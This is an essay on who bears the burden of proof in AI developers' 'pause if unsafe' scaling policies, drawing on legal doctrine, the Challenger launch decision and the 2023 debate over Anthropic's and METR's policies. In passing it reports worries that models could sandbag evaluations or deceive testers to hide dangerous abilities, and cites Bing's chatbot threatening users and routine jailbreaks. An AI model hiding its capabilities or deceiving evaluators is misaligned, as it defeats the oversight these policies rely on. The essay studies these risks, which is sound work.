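# Who Must Prove What: The Burden of Proof in "Pause if Unsafe" AI Safety Commitments

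## What a burden of proof is and how capability-triggered commitments work

A scaling policy is a document in which an AI developer commits to add safeguards, or stop until it has them, once a model reaches a named dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Companies also call it a frontier safety framework or a preparedness framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

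Critics object that a promise to pause if a model is unsafe lets work continue until someone proves the danger, and that this task falls to safety researchers. Defenders reply that a well-written policy requires the developer to show that each risky step is safe before taking it. Both sides are arguing about the burden of proof, a legal term that people use in several different senses.

### Four questions inside one phrase

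Courts often have to rule without being able to find out what happened. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. It is often confused with three related ideas. The default is what happens if nobody proves anything. The burden of production is the duty to gather and present the evidence. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of proof.

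In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court decided who bears the burden of proof at a hearing where parents challenge the plan that a school district must write for their disabled child. The statute did not specify, so the Court put the burden on the party seeking relief, which it called the typical arrangement. The district's plan therefore stands unless the parents show that it is inappropriate, and they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

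Courts usually place the burden of proof on the party seeking relief, but this practice does not transfer easily to AI. A developer that wants to train its next model and a critic who wants it to stop are both asking for something. Which of them is "seeking relief" depends on what state of affairs we consider normal.

Terminology also varies between authors. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, for instance, uses "burden of proof" to mean roughly the duty to bring evidence, which textbooks call the burden of production. The article illustrates why the allocation matters: if nobody introduces any evidence, whichever party has the burden loses, whether plaintiff or defendant.

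The default and the burden of proof usually favour the same side, but not always. A theatre opens every night without anyone proving that there is no fire, so the default is that the show goes on. But when the alarm rings, everybody leaves even though most alarms are false, so inconclusive evidence of a fire is enough to stop the show.

### The Challenger conference call

During a conference call on the evening of January 27, 1986, the burden of proof for launching the Space Shuttle Challenger shifted from one side to the other, and one of the executives involved noticed only days later. The shuttle and its crew of seven were lost on the morning of January 28. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the loss, took testimony from many of the people on the call.

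Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would seal more slowly in the cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53 degrees, and more hot gas had got past the first O-ring on that flight than on any other. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53 degrees.

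Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected. George Hardy said he was appalled, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75 degrees had also shown soot past the seal, which suggested that temperature was not the cause. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, admitted he could not put a number on his concern. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour. They came back still concerned about temperature, called the data inconclusive, and recommended launch.

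Boisjoly testified that a colleague had summed up the meeting best by saying it was up to the engineers to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund similarly said that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "the roles kind of switched".

| | Usual readiness review | Call of January 27, as Boisjoly and Lund described it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No launch until the contractor certifies its part | Launch on schedule |
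| Who gathers the evidence | Thiokol | Thiokol |
| Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | Those who want to launch | Those who want to wait |
| Standard of proof | Enough data to support a launch | Near-certainty that the seals will fail |

The switch may have been easy to miss because the burden of production (the second row) never moved. Thiokol's engineers drew up charts and presented them, as they always had.

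Nobody could have met the standard in the right-hand column. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, told Boisjoly that five of the seals had held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Brian Russell, then a program manager at Thiokol, made a similar point in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. The engineers had argued that the cold raised the risk significantly, but the officials on the call wanted proof of failure, which Russell calls impossible to give.

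Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, gave the Commission a different account. He said that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules, and that a 53-degree limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. His view that launching was the default had some merit, because Thiokol had certified its boosters in writing on January 9 without mentioning the O-rings. Once a contractor has met its burden of proof, everyone downstream treats "go" as the normal state, and anyone who raises a doubt later has to argue against it.

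For the O-rings, the claim that the burden of proof was reversed rests on what Boisjoly and Lund said. The Commission itself found that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The Commission did write that NASA "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe", but it was referring to another contractor, Rockwell, and another hazard, ice on the launch pad, which played no part in the accident.

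### A standard of proof as a number

Suppose that going ahead gains B if the system is safe and loses H if it is dangerous, and that waiting gains and loses nothing. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. The expected value of going ahead is then

(1 − p)B − pH.

This is above zero when B is greater than p(B + H). So the rule is to go ahead only if

p < B / (B + H).

If the harm is as large as the gain, the limit is B/(2B), or 50%, and going ahead makes sense whenever safety is more likely than not. If the harm is 99 times the gain, the limit is B/(100B), or 1%, so the party that wants to proceed must be 99% sure that the system is safe.

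Choosing a standard of proof amounts to choosing this number, whether or not anyone calculates it. A manager who will stop only when failure is 99% certain is acting as if H were B/99. For a shuttle launch, where B is what NASA gains by flying today instead of on a warmer day, the 99% standard implicitly values the vehicle and its crew at about a hundredth of that gain, though no one on the call believed this.

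Legal scholars have used the same reasoning for courts. A Yale Law Journal article, *Burden of Proof*, compares a court's evidence threshold with a doctor's threshold for treating a patient, which depends on how much the treatment helps the sick and how much it harms the healthy. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that judges should minimize the expected harm from their errors, and uses this rule to derive how confident a judge must be before finding guilt. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, then under this formula a jury must be about 91% sure of guilt to convict.

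On this view, the burden of proof and the standard of proof are hard to separate. "The developer must prove safety to 99%" and "stop if the chance of danger is above 1%" are the same rule. Who carries the burden matters most when nobody can credibly estimate that chance, as is usual with new technology.

B and H both measure a difference from waiting. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, H shrinks to the harm that the developer adds, its marginal risk, and the highest permitted p rises. Waiting can also give the developer time to learn more. If a test that costs c would settle whether release is safe, testing first is worth (1 − p)B − c, which beats releasing immediately whenever p is greater than c/H. With H equal to B and a test that costs a hundredth of B, a developer should test first at any p above 1%, even though the bare rule would let it proceed at 49%.

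### From threat to pause

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal for such policies in September 2023, a week after Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, traced the idea to early 2023, when METR worked it out with advisers including the researcher Paul Christiano. In a 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter said the idea is for a company to ask which abilities a model could show that the company would be unprepared to handle today.

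METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* lists five components of such a policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. METR's example, biological weapons, is the easiest to work through.

The threat is that a model could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols that few people now have the expertise to carry out. The developer turns this threat into a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its current protections no longer suffice. Anthropic's version 2.2 set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy such weapons. OpenAI's comparable threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

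The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do the dangerous task. In Painter's description of good practice, evaluators set harder and harder tasks until the model starts to fail, so that they can put an upper bound on its ability.

METR asked for two safeguards if the model is over the threshold. The developer must prevent users, inside and outside the company, from getting the model's help with a weapon. It must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them can remove the refusals.

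What the developer pauses depends on which safeguard is missing. If it lacks reliable protection against misuse, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If its security is inadequate, it protects the weights as best it can and builds no more models with that ability until it has fixed this. For the most extreme abilities, METR contemplated an indefinite pause.

METR argued that people who disagree about AI risk could all accept the scheme. If the dangerous abilities are far off, the commitments do not take effect and sceptics lose nothing, and if the abilities arrive, the developer has already agreed what to do. Painter added that once a missing safeguard can hold up the next model, managers hire for security and safety work that they would otherwise treat as a sideline. METR's case was conditional on the evaluations being accurate enough, and it wrote that voluntary commitments would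 not be sufficient. It also proposed an escape clause under which a developer might in some scenarios continue scaling if it judged other developers' scaling to be unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other remedies, and told its employees, its board and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Many companies have adopted safety policies, but the contents vary considerably. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a policy, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the twelve published policies, METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR made this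 count before Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026.

A company's clause may also be unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* assessed the same number of companies and found their commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. By July 2026 five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that these had "weak teeth".

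### Two gates

A model under a scaling policy faces two checks, a capability gate and a safeguards gate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the common pattern as a capability evaluation before the developer adds safeguards, and an analysis of the remaining risk, or a safety case, afterwards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The developer argues at the capability gate that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and at the safeguards gate that the model has it but the safeguards are adequate.

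Company policies often place the burden of proof differently at different gates. Amazon's framework calls for safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, this puts the burden at the capability gate on whoever believes the model is dangerous, because an unclear result would not trigger the safeguards. OpenAI's framework bars the company from deploying a model that has reached its "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimized the risk, so at the deployment gate OpenAI has to make the case for release.

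The weaker gate can decide the outcome, because the stricter one never applies to a model that is never found to cross the threshold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has the ability, and that the test detects it 80% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability is still 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. If the harm would be 99 times the gain, the permitted chance is 1%, less than half of that. Yet a policy that requires safeguards only once the ability has been demonstrated would let the model through without any.

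Companies do not always take the lenient reading. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Ruling this out is becoming harder. Painter warned in early 2025 that arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities were weakening. On research tasks that METR had designed to take a person eight hours, models already did about as well as people did in their first two hours.

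Anthropic ran into the difficulty a year later. Under its policy at the time, if a model crossed the threshold for automating AI research, the company had to produce an affirmative case, a positive argument with evidence, about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, so the obligation did not apply. In the same notice, it conceded that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, under a separate promise it had made a few months before.

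## The charge that "pause if unsafe" puts the burden on safety researchers, and the replies

Critics made this charge in 2023, mostly in blog posts, and defenders answered in the comments. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), an index page on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use, lists the main posts from that autumn. Some defenders disclosed a stake in the outcome. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, had worked on drafting the company's policy. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. Paul Christiano advised METR on responsible scaling policies and was advocating for them.

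### Three reasons to make developers show safety

In *Shifting the burden of proof* (2023), Akash Wasil, who writes on AI policy, objected to a habit he saw among people who work on capability evaluations. He wrote that evaluators look for evidence of danger, and if they find none, everyone assumes the model is safe. He had heard people say that companies should be free to deploy any model in which METR could find nothing wrong. Wasil wanted the developer to produce evidence of safety and a government body to review it, and he gave three reasons.

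One argument is that the possible harm far exceeds the gain. Wasil weighed the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity against having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. In the rule p < B/(B + H), this makes the harm, H, enormous and the permitted chance of danger, p, tiny. This supports a strict standard of proof but does not settle who must meet it. A developer that expects its rivals to go ahead anyway will also estimate H to be much lower.

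He also argued that tests may miss the danger, because dangerous abilities could emerge suddenly, the science of evaluation may not mature in time, and a model with an incentive to deceive its testers could hide what it can do. This matters for the burden of proof because, if he is right, the evidence will often be inconclusive. Wasil granted that progress might be gradual and failures easy to notice, but thought it extremely risky to bet on that.

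Finally, developers have more money, more expertise and better access to the models than outside auditors do. This supports giving them the burden of production. It is a weaker reason to give them the burden of proof, because a company can run every test itself under a rule that lets it proceed whenever the results are unclear.

Wasil modeled his approach on the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The drug company runs the studies, reports the risks and waits for approval at each phase, rather than the FDA sending out auditors to discover whether a new drug is dangerous. The comparison fits releasing an AI model better than training one. One participant in the later debate agreed that those who want to scale should probably bear the burden, but worried that the evidence of safety might come only from the scaling that the rule forbids. Approval in phases solves this for release, since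 a company can study a finished model before selling it, but there is much less to study before a model is trained. Wasil confined his post to existing models, though he thought a full regime would probably need evaluations before training too.

### Would a duty to prove safety be a ban?

Several people replied that no developer could meet such a burden. One forum commenter wrote that a rule requiring proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt would, on its most obvious reading, ban all AI development, because nobody knew what such a proof would look like. If officials enforced the rule less literally, the commenter expected it to drift away from safety. Large companies with compliance departments would file six-thousand-page "proofs", or developers would prove something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur.

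Karnofsky asked Wasil how high a burden of proof he had in mind. He gave the example of a model whose weights might be stolen and which later advances might make catastrophically dangerous. Nobody had any idea how to rule this out definitively, he wrote, so requiring developers to do so before any further scaling amounted to an immediate pause. A lower burden might be compatible with scaling policies.

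Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt, two LessWrong writers, discussed the same problem in a 2023 dialogue, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* One of them thought good affirmative cases were unlikely within five years if they had to rest on something like mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, so requiring them would come close to a ban.

*Shifting the burden of proof* gave a full or nearly full understanding of a model's decision-making as its example of adequate evidence. Wasil offered the example tentatively and said that until companies could prove safety, "we should err on the side of caution". If the five-year forecast is right, this would mean a pause until at least 2028.

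The objection works against Wasil's example but not against putting the burden on developers in general, because a rule can do that without requiring near-complete understanding of the model. Karnofsky and Wasil mostly disagreed about the standard of proof, though both called it the burden.

### "Keep going" until someone shows danger

Wasil thought the versions of a scaling policy published by Anthropic and METR turned the habit he had objected to into a commitment. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he said that, as he understood it, the labs had refused a regime in which they must show that scaling is safe, so the designers had settled for asking them to check for imminent danger and at least consider stopping if proof turned up. He described the result as "just keep going until we can prove" that the model is highly dangerous.

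A commenter, whose name is missing from the copies of the thread, gave two answers. The first was that a good policy does put the burden of proof on the lab, because the lab must make a high-quality safety argument before each risky action, whether that is further scaling or a wider release. The commenter thought Anthropic's policy already did this in a simple form. Anthropic sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), and it argued that tests had placed its current model at ASL-2, below the level at which serious risks begin. The commenter put the overall risk below 1% as long as that exact argument held.

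The commenter also acknowledged that the argument would eventually fail. A model might learn to do badly on tests deliberately, or some dangerous action might be easier than the test tasks. Abilities might also jump between rounds of tests, since Anthropic had promised to test only once per fourfold increase in effective computing power. It was also unclear whether the safety arguments in voluntary policies would be any good.

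The second reply was that making a lab check whether its own model is dangerous already puts the burden of proof on the lab. This confuses the burden of producing evidence with the burden of persuasion. The lab must produce the evidence, but if the results are ambiguous and the policy allows it to go ahead, the burden of persuasion falls on the people who are worried.

Whether the first answer holds depends on the policy's wording. In its short summary, METR asked which observations would indicate that it is "(or strongly might be)" unsafe to continue. That standard requires less than proof of danger, but a developer that merely cannot rule out danger may still continue.

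Anthropic's first policy was cautious partly because it set a low trigger. A model reached ASL-3 if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half the tasks in a test for early signs of autonomous self-replication. Anthropic also counted abilities that the model could gain from extra work costing less than 1% of its training. A commenter on Christiano's post *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), who had helped draft the test methods, added that a 10% success rate was enough to pass a task, and that testers should spend about $1,000 of computation on each. A model could therefore trigger the pause while failing most of its attempts. Christiano estimated a chance of well over 90% that this threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe.

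An early trigger has some of the same effect as putting the burden of proof on the developer, because it misses fewer real dangers, though it raises more false alarms. But it works only for dangers that somebody has written a test for.

The defenders later got some support on this point. According to *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Anthropic's policy came to require ASL-3 security as soon as the company determined that it could not rule out ASL-3, and Anthropic said this was the case for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. The company had to apply the safeguards even though the evidence was inconclusive, as it should when the developer bears the burden of proof.

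### When "we don't know" counts as failure

Simeon Campos reached Wasil's conclusion by studying the safety standards of older industries. He had spent several months on them, mainly in nuclear power, and had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, which he posted as simeon_c (2023), describes a process in which an organisation first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will tolerate. It then lists the threats, estimates the risk from each, and reduces that risk until it falls below the limit. The organisation fails if it cannot show that the risk is below the limit, even if the reason is that it doesn't know how large the risk is.

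Nuclear engineers can work this way. The U.S. regulator requires reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years. Because designers know how reactors fail, they can argue that their designs meet this limit. Nobody had comparable knowledge of how large language models fail.

Campos objected that scaling policies skip the first step, which is to state an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic's original policy called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own outside the company. He said it matters a great deal whether this means one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a probability below one in a thousand. METR's example for biological weapons had the same gap. It set the limit at the point where a model would make most people with a life sciences degree about as capable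 as a specialist with a PhD. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, nobody can say whether it would be fine for a model to do this for only 10% of them.

He expected critics to reply that no harm was in sight, so the burden of proof should fall on those who claim danger. He answered that there had already been warnings. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users after months of testing, and no provider could stop people from getting around its models' restrictions. He answered those who considered these failures too small to matter by quoting Feynman on the eroded seals of the Space Shuttle. Feynman argued that the designers had not expected the erosion, and that the absence of a disaster so far did not guarantee safety.

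Campos's numbers are much less well supported than his argument. He asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported estimates above 1% and as high as 5%. He did not say how many people he asked or how they arrived at their figures. He seems to have known that this was not enough, since he also proposed that an independent body choose a representative panel to estimate such risks with a published method.

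One reply under Christiano's post accepted that dangers nobody has thought of are a valid reason for concern. But the writer did not think anyone could move the burden of proof "by fiat", because governments and companies will act only if they are convinced that such a danger could cause a catastrophe before a lab would stop. The writer would have voted for stricter protections on any system bigger than LLaMA, a model Meta released in early 2023, but acknowledged not being the median voter.

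This is a fair description of how burdens of proof shift, but it doesn't address Campos's claim about where the burden ought to lie. Wasil and Campos were themselves trying to convince people.

Another point in the reply was that a specific policy gives outsiders something definite to criticise, unlike a vague promise to be safe. The other person in the exchange agreed but worried that a lab that had solved every problem it knew about might believe it had solved them all. A commenter under Hubinger's post had seen this in neuroscience, where researchers keep running experiments on "attention" because they can measure reaction times and brain waves, though many admit informally that they still have no idea what attention is.

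### Could the 2023 conditions ever stop a company?

Wasil complained that he could not tell from Anthropic's policy when the company would pause, for how long, or what would let it resume. Hubinger replied that the conditions were in bold type on the second page. Anthropic would pause whenever its scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for the model's level. For ASL-3, the procedures included security that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to defeat, and that states could defeat only at significant expense. They also included a test in which world-class experts try and fail to get the model to help cause a catastrophe.

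Habryka objected more narrowly that the test by experts governed deployment but did not limit training. In his view, the security measures were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it chose, and he could not picture a situation in which the company wanted to continue but could not. None of the conditions depended on what the model turned out to be like. If he was right, the policy required Anthropic to spend money but imposed no burden of proof it could fail to meet.

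Hubinger conceded that this was a relatively weak pausing commitment, but held that the order mattered, because scaling would have to wait if the security work was unfinished when an ASL-3 model arrived. Someone in the thread set up a prediction market, which at one point gave a 35% chance that Anthropic would pause for at least a month.

Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but had promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model. Wasil noted that a blog post with a definition and a few sentences about methods would satisfy the promise. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one speaker gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would publish ASL-4 evaluations and some specific safeguards within two years, provided that no model reached ASL-3 first. The other roughly agreed but worried about the remaining 40%, in which the policy would have taken the pressure off Anthropic and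 then never materialised.

Anthropic did define the thresholds. Hubinger later cited two, one for weapons of mass destruction and one for automating AI research, and said that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 before release and found it below both.

The security condition fared worse. Greenblatt reports that Anthropic weakened its ASL-3 security requirement at the last minute, around the release of Opus 4. He found the justification dubious and suspected from the timing that the company had been out of compliance before the change, though he could not confirm this from outside. He added that other companies' security commitments were worse. Hubinger had said this condition could trigger a pause on its own, but the company relaxed it when it came to apply. The episode also counts slightly against Habryka, since a company has little reason to weaken a checklist it can easily complete.

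### Whether a weak rule blocks a stronger one

Hubinger replied to Campos in a comment on the post. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient and said that nobody really disagreed about that. He thought the important question was whether adopting them would make good regulation easier or harder to pass.

Wasil thought it would be harder, for two reasons. A weak policy can set the wrong frame, leading a government to copy the rule that companies may keep scaling until auditors show clear signs of danger. It can also use up a short period of political attention. He had in mind the British government, which was then looking for something substantive to show for its concern about AI. If companies gave ministers a mild measure to announce as the responsible thing, the result could be worse than if safety advocates had united behind something stronger.

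Campos expected companies to lobby for the weak version on the grounds that pausing was unrealistic. He thought policymakers would have trouble telling the weak version from a strong one, since the difference lay in details that the policies did not quantify. He also rejected the promise that a first version would improve. He knew that standards had tightened in fields such as aviation, but only after decades and a series of crashes, and he asked for evidence that this had ever happened within five years.

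Hubinger had set out the opposite view in the post *RSPs are pauses done right*. In his account, labs first commit to stop at named levels of ability, and governments then make those commitments law. The policies openly don't specify what would count as evidence of safety for a model that might be able to take over, because nobody knows yet. Once researchers learn how to show that they understand what such a model is doing, governments require that understanding before a lab can go further.

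He expected governments to do their part for three reasons. They find it easy to act when most companies have accepted a standard and a few are racing ahead without it. Political success tends to bring more influence, so an early win makes the next one easier. He also expected repeated opportunities for legislation as AI grew in economic importance.

He also asked why people who wanted an immediate pause, and who presumably had some condition in mind for ending it, wouldn't write that condition into a scaling policy.

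Christiano advocated for voluntary policies because he believed they would make effective regulation more likely, and he did not regard them as a substitute for it. He expected companies to adopt them unevenly and with poor oversight, and thought that a sufficiently competent state would regulate at once.

Christiano also wrote that a very good policy, implemented well, could cut the risk by perhaps a factor of ten. Wasil found the figure hard to believe and worried that policymakers who heard it would conclude that the plan reduced the risks enough. In the comments on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano explained that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination" to regulate AI, and in a further exchange he assumed export controls on countries that held out. The tenfold figure therefore describes a global regime that has grown out of scaling policies.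 A sceptical commenter there first estimated that even this regime would cut the risk by a factor of about 1.15, or about 13%, and after some argument raised the estimate to about 1.25, or 20%.

Karnofsky's position was the most mixed. In *We're Not Ready* he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause now. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, between 10% and 90% if such AI came soon. But he feared a partial pause, in which only some countries stop, or a ban covers large training runs but not other kinds of progress. After such a ban ended, progress might be faster than if nobody had paused.

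He favoured scaling policies because people who doubted the danger could accept them too. He thought it wrong to oppose an improvement on the grounds that others might mistake it for a solution. He preferred to accept it, argue that it was insufficient, and win that argument. A commenter, aysja, replied that a policy is not an improvement if people end up thinking it is enough.

One result of this exchange was a change to METR's announcement. Wasil had complained that it did not make clear that such policies were insufficient. Karnofsky later acknowledged that the early statements could have emphasised this more, and mentioned that METR had updated its post, which now describes the policies as a first step.

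### Shifted compared with what?

Critics say that scaling policies shift the burden of proof onto safety researchers, while defenders say the policies shift it onto developers. The two sides often have different starting points in mind.

| Compared with | Who loses there if the evidence is unclear | What survives of the critics' case | What survives of the defenders' case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy at all | Whoever wants the company to stop | The policy may reassure people falsely, and its conditions may never bind | The developer has to test its models and name in advance what would stop it |
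| A licensing regime like the FDA's | The developer | The policy leaves more of the burden on outsiders, and the company judges its own evidence | A licence that requires proof of safety could be a ban |
| The law that might otherwise have passed | Depends on the law | The policy may have replaced something stricter | The policy may have made a strict law more likely |

Without a policy, anyone who wants a company to stop has to find evidence of danger, often without access to the model, and then persuade the company to care. Safety researchers carried that burden before the first scaling policy existed, so compared with having no policy, the policies did not create it. Even a weak policy moves a little of it to the company. METR used this baseline when it wrote that good policies would significantly reduce risk relative to "business as usual". This is the defenders' strongest argument. Critics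 can still doubt, as Habryka does, that the conditions bind, or argue that a reassuring document could lead people to stop watching.

The critics are right when scaling policies are compared with a licensing regime. A drug company cannot sell a product unless it can show that the product is safe. A developer under a scaling policy may have promised to argue for safety before each step. At best, this promise imposes the same burden of proof, but the developer still decides whether its own argument is good enough. Christiano and Karnofsky hardly contested this, since both wanted regulation stricter than what companies would impose on themselves. Of the defenders' arguments, only the one about bans still holds against licensing, and it is a reason to limit how strict the standard for a licence can be.

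Whether the critics should have opposed the policies or only asked for more depends on the third comparison, which requires a guess about politics. Suppose a strict law would cut the risk by S and voluntary policies would cut it by a smaller amount V. The law passes with probability q if there are no voluntary policies and r if there are, and if it fails in the second case, the policies still apply. The expected cut in risk is then qS without the policies and rS + (1 − r)V with them.

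If S is 50%, V is 10% and q is 40%, the expected cut is 20% without the policies. With them, it is larger if r is above 25%. The policies could lower the law's chances from 40% to 30% and still do more good than harm, but lowering them to 20% would do net harm. If the law had only a 20% chance to begin with, the policies would do no net harm even if they prevented it from passing.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what each argument requires. Hubinger believed that r was higher than q, in which case there is no trade-off and everyone should support the policies. Wasil's argument requires a fairly high q or a V close to zero. He hoped for a high q but did not claim that a well-run regime like the FDA's was more likely than not. Habryka's argument supports a V close to zero, because if the conditions never bind, the policies have almost no value and any fall in the law's chances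 makes them harmful. Anthropic's weakening of its security requirement is some evidence for a low V, though the safeguards it had to apply to Opus 4 when it could not rule out ASL-3 are some evidence against.

Nobody can observe q, since the policies did appear, but laws passed since 2023 give an indirect test. A statute that only requires a company to publish its policy and follow it turns whatever burden the company chose into law, as Wasil feared. A statute that sets its own default, under which the developer loses when the evidence is unclear, would count in Hubinger's favour. Christiano wrote that he would have significant reservations about scaling policies if he thought they made regulation harder, so he and Wasil disagreed about a forecast and should accept the same evidence on it.

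## What the policy allows when nothing has been proved

The 2023 debate treated scaling policies as one class of document, but each company writes its own default, often in a single sentence about when it must add safeguards. Compare two made-up versions:

- If evaluations show that a model can do X, the developer adds safeguards.
- Unless the developer shows that a model is far from X, it adds safeguards.

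Both rules require the developer to add safeguards when tests clearly show that the model can do X, and both let it carry on when tests clearly show that the model is far from X. The rules differ only when the evidence shows neither, perhaps because the tests were weak or gave mixed results, or because nobody ran them. In that case, the "if" rule lets the developer carry on despite suspicions of danger, while the "unless" rule requires it to add the safeguards.

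Finding the default in a real policy means asking what the company may do next if nobody has tested the model at all, and what it may do if it has run every test and its own staff disagree about the results. The two answers can differ, as they did for the theatre and its fire alarm.

Many policies use neither wording. A company may promise to act when a model "reaches" a threshold, without saying what evidence would show that it has. Taken literally, the duty begins when the model gains the ability, whether or not anyone has noticed. In practice a company acts on what it believes, so the default depends on how it decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and the reader has to look for that procedure elsewhere in the document.

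The verb "determine" doesn't settle the matter either. A company that must add safeguards if it determines that a model is above the threshold can proceed without determining anything, whereas one that may proceed only if it determines that the model is below the threshold has to wait. Anthropic has written its rule both ways.

### An alarm with a buffer

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for the next level of danger after every fourfold rise in effective compute. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods, so a better method raises it even if the company uses no more chips.

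Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a dangerous model should need about six times the effective compute of one that just triggers them. The buffer had to exceed the fourfold growth in effective compute allowed between tests. Suppose the tests trigger at an effective compute of T, so that danger begins at 6T. A model tested just below T passes, and may reach almost 4T by the next test. It could grow by another half while Anthropic's staff run that test and still be below 6T. With a threefold buffer, the model could have passed the danger level, 3T, before anyone tested it again.

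Until a warning sign appeared, nobody had to argue that the model was safe. Anthropic promised to forecast before each training run how likely the model was to reach the next level, but it described these forecasts as information for executives and the board, not as commitments. Even a forecast of 40% would not have required any action.

Once a model triggered a test, the burden of proof moved to Anthropic. If the stronger security was not ready, the company had to pause training and study the model. It could resume without that security only after confirming that the model was not close to the next level of danger, writing new tests and revising the policy. If the model was close, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined the next level and put the security measures for it in place.

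The scheme depended on the buffer being as large as Anthropic intended. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Some of its tests had also left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the added risk to be minimal. But if the true buffer had been twofold, the policy would have allowed a model to grow to almost twice the dangerous level between one test and the next.

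### Having to show that the model is far away

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reversed the default. The company could keep its existing safeguards only if it made an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below every capability threshold. If it was "unable to make the required showing", it would act as though the model had crossed one. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a substantial period in which it would add the safeguards even though it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule the threshold out.

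The case had four parts. Anthropic had to argue that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and that no untested route carried substantial risk. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, and explain the results. It had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get versions of the model without safety training, which can hide an ability, to do the dangerous work. And it had to informally forecast how much results might improve before the next round of testing.

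The requirement to rule out untested routes partly answers the complaint in the 2023 debate that an early alarm protects only against dangers somebody has written a test for. Under version 1.0, a danger that nobody had thought of did not restrict Anthropic, whereas version 2.0 required the company to argue that it had not missed anything important. That argument can still be wrong, but reviewers can challenge it.

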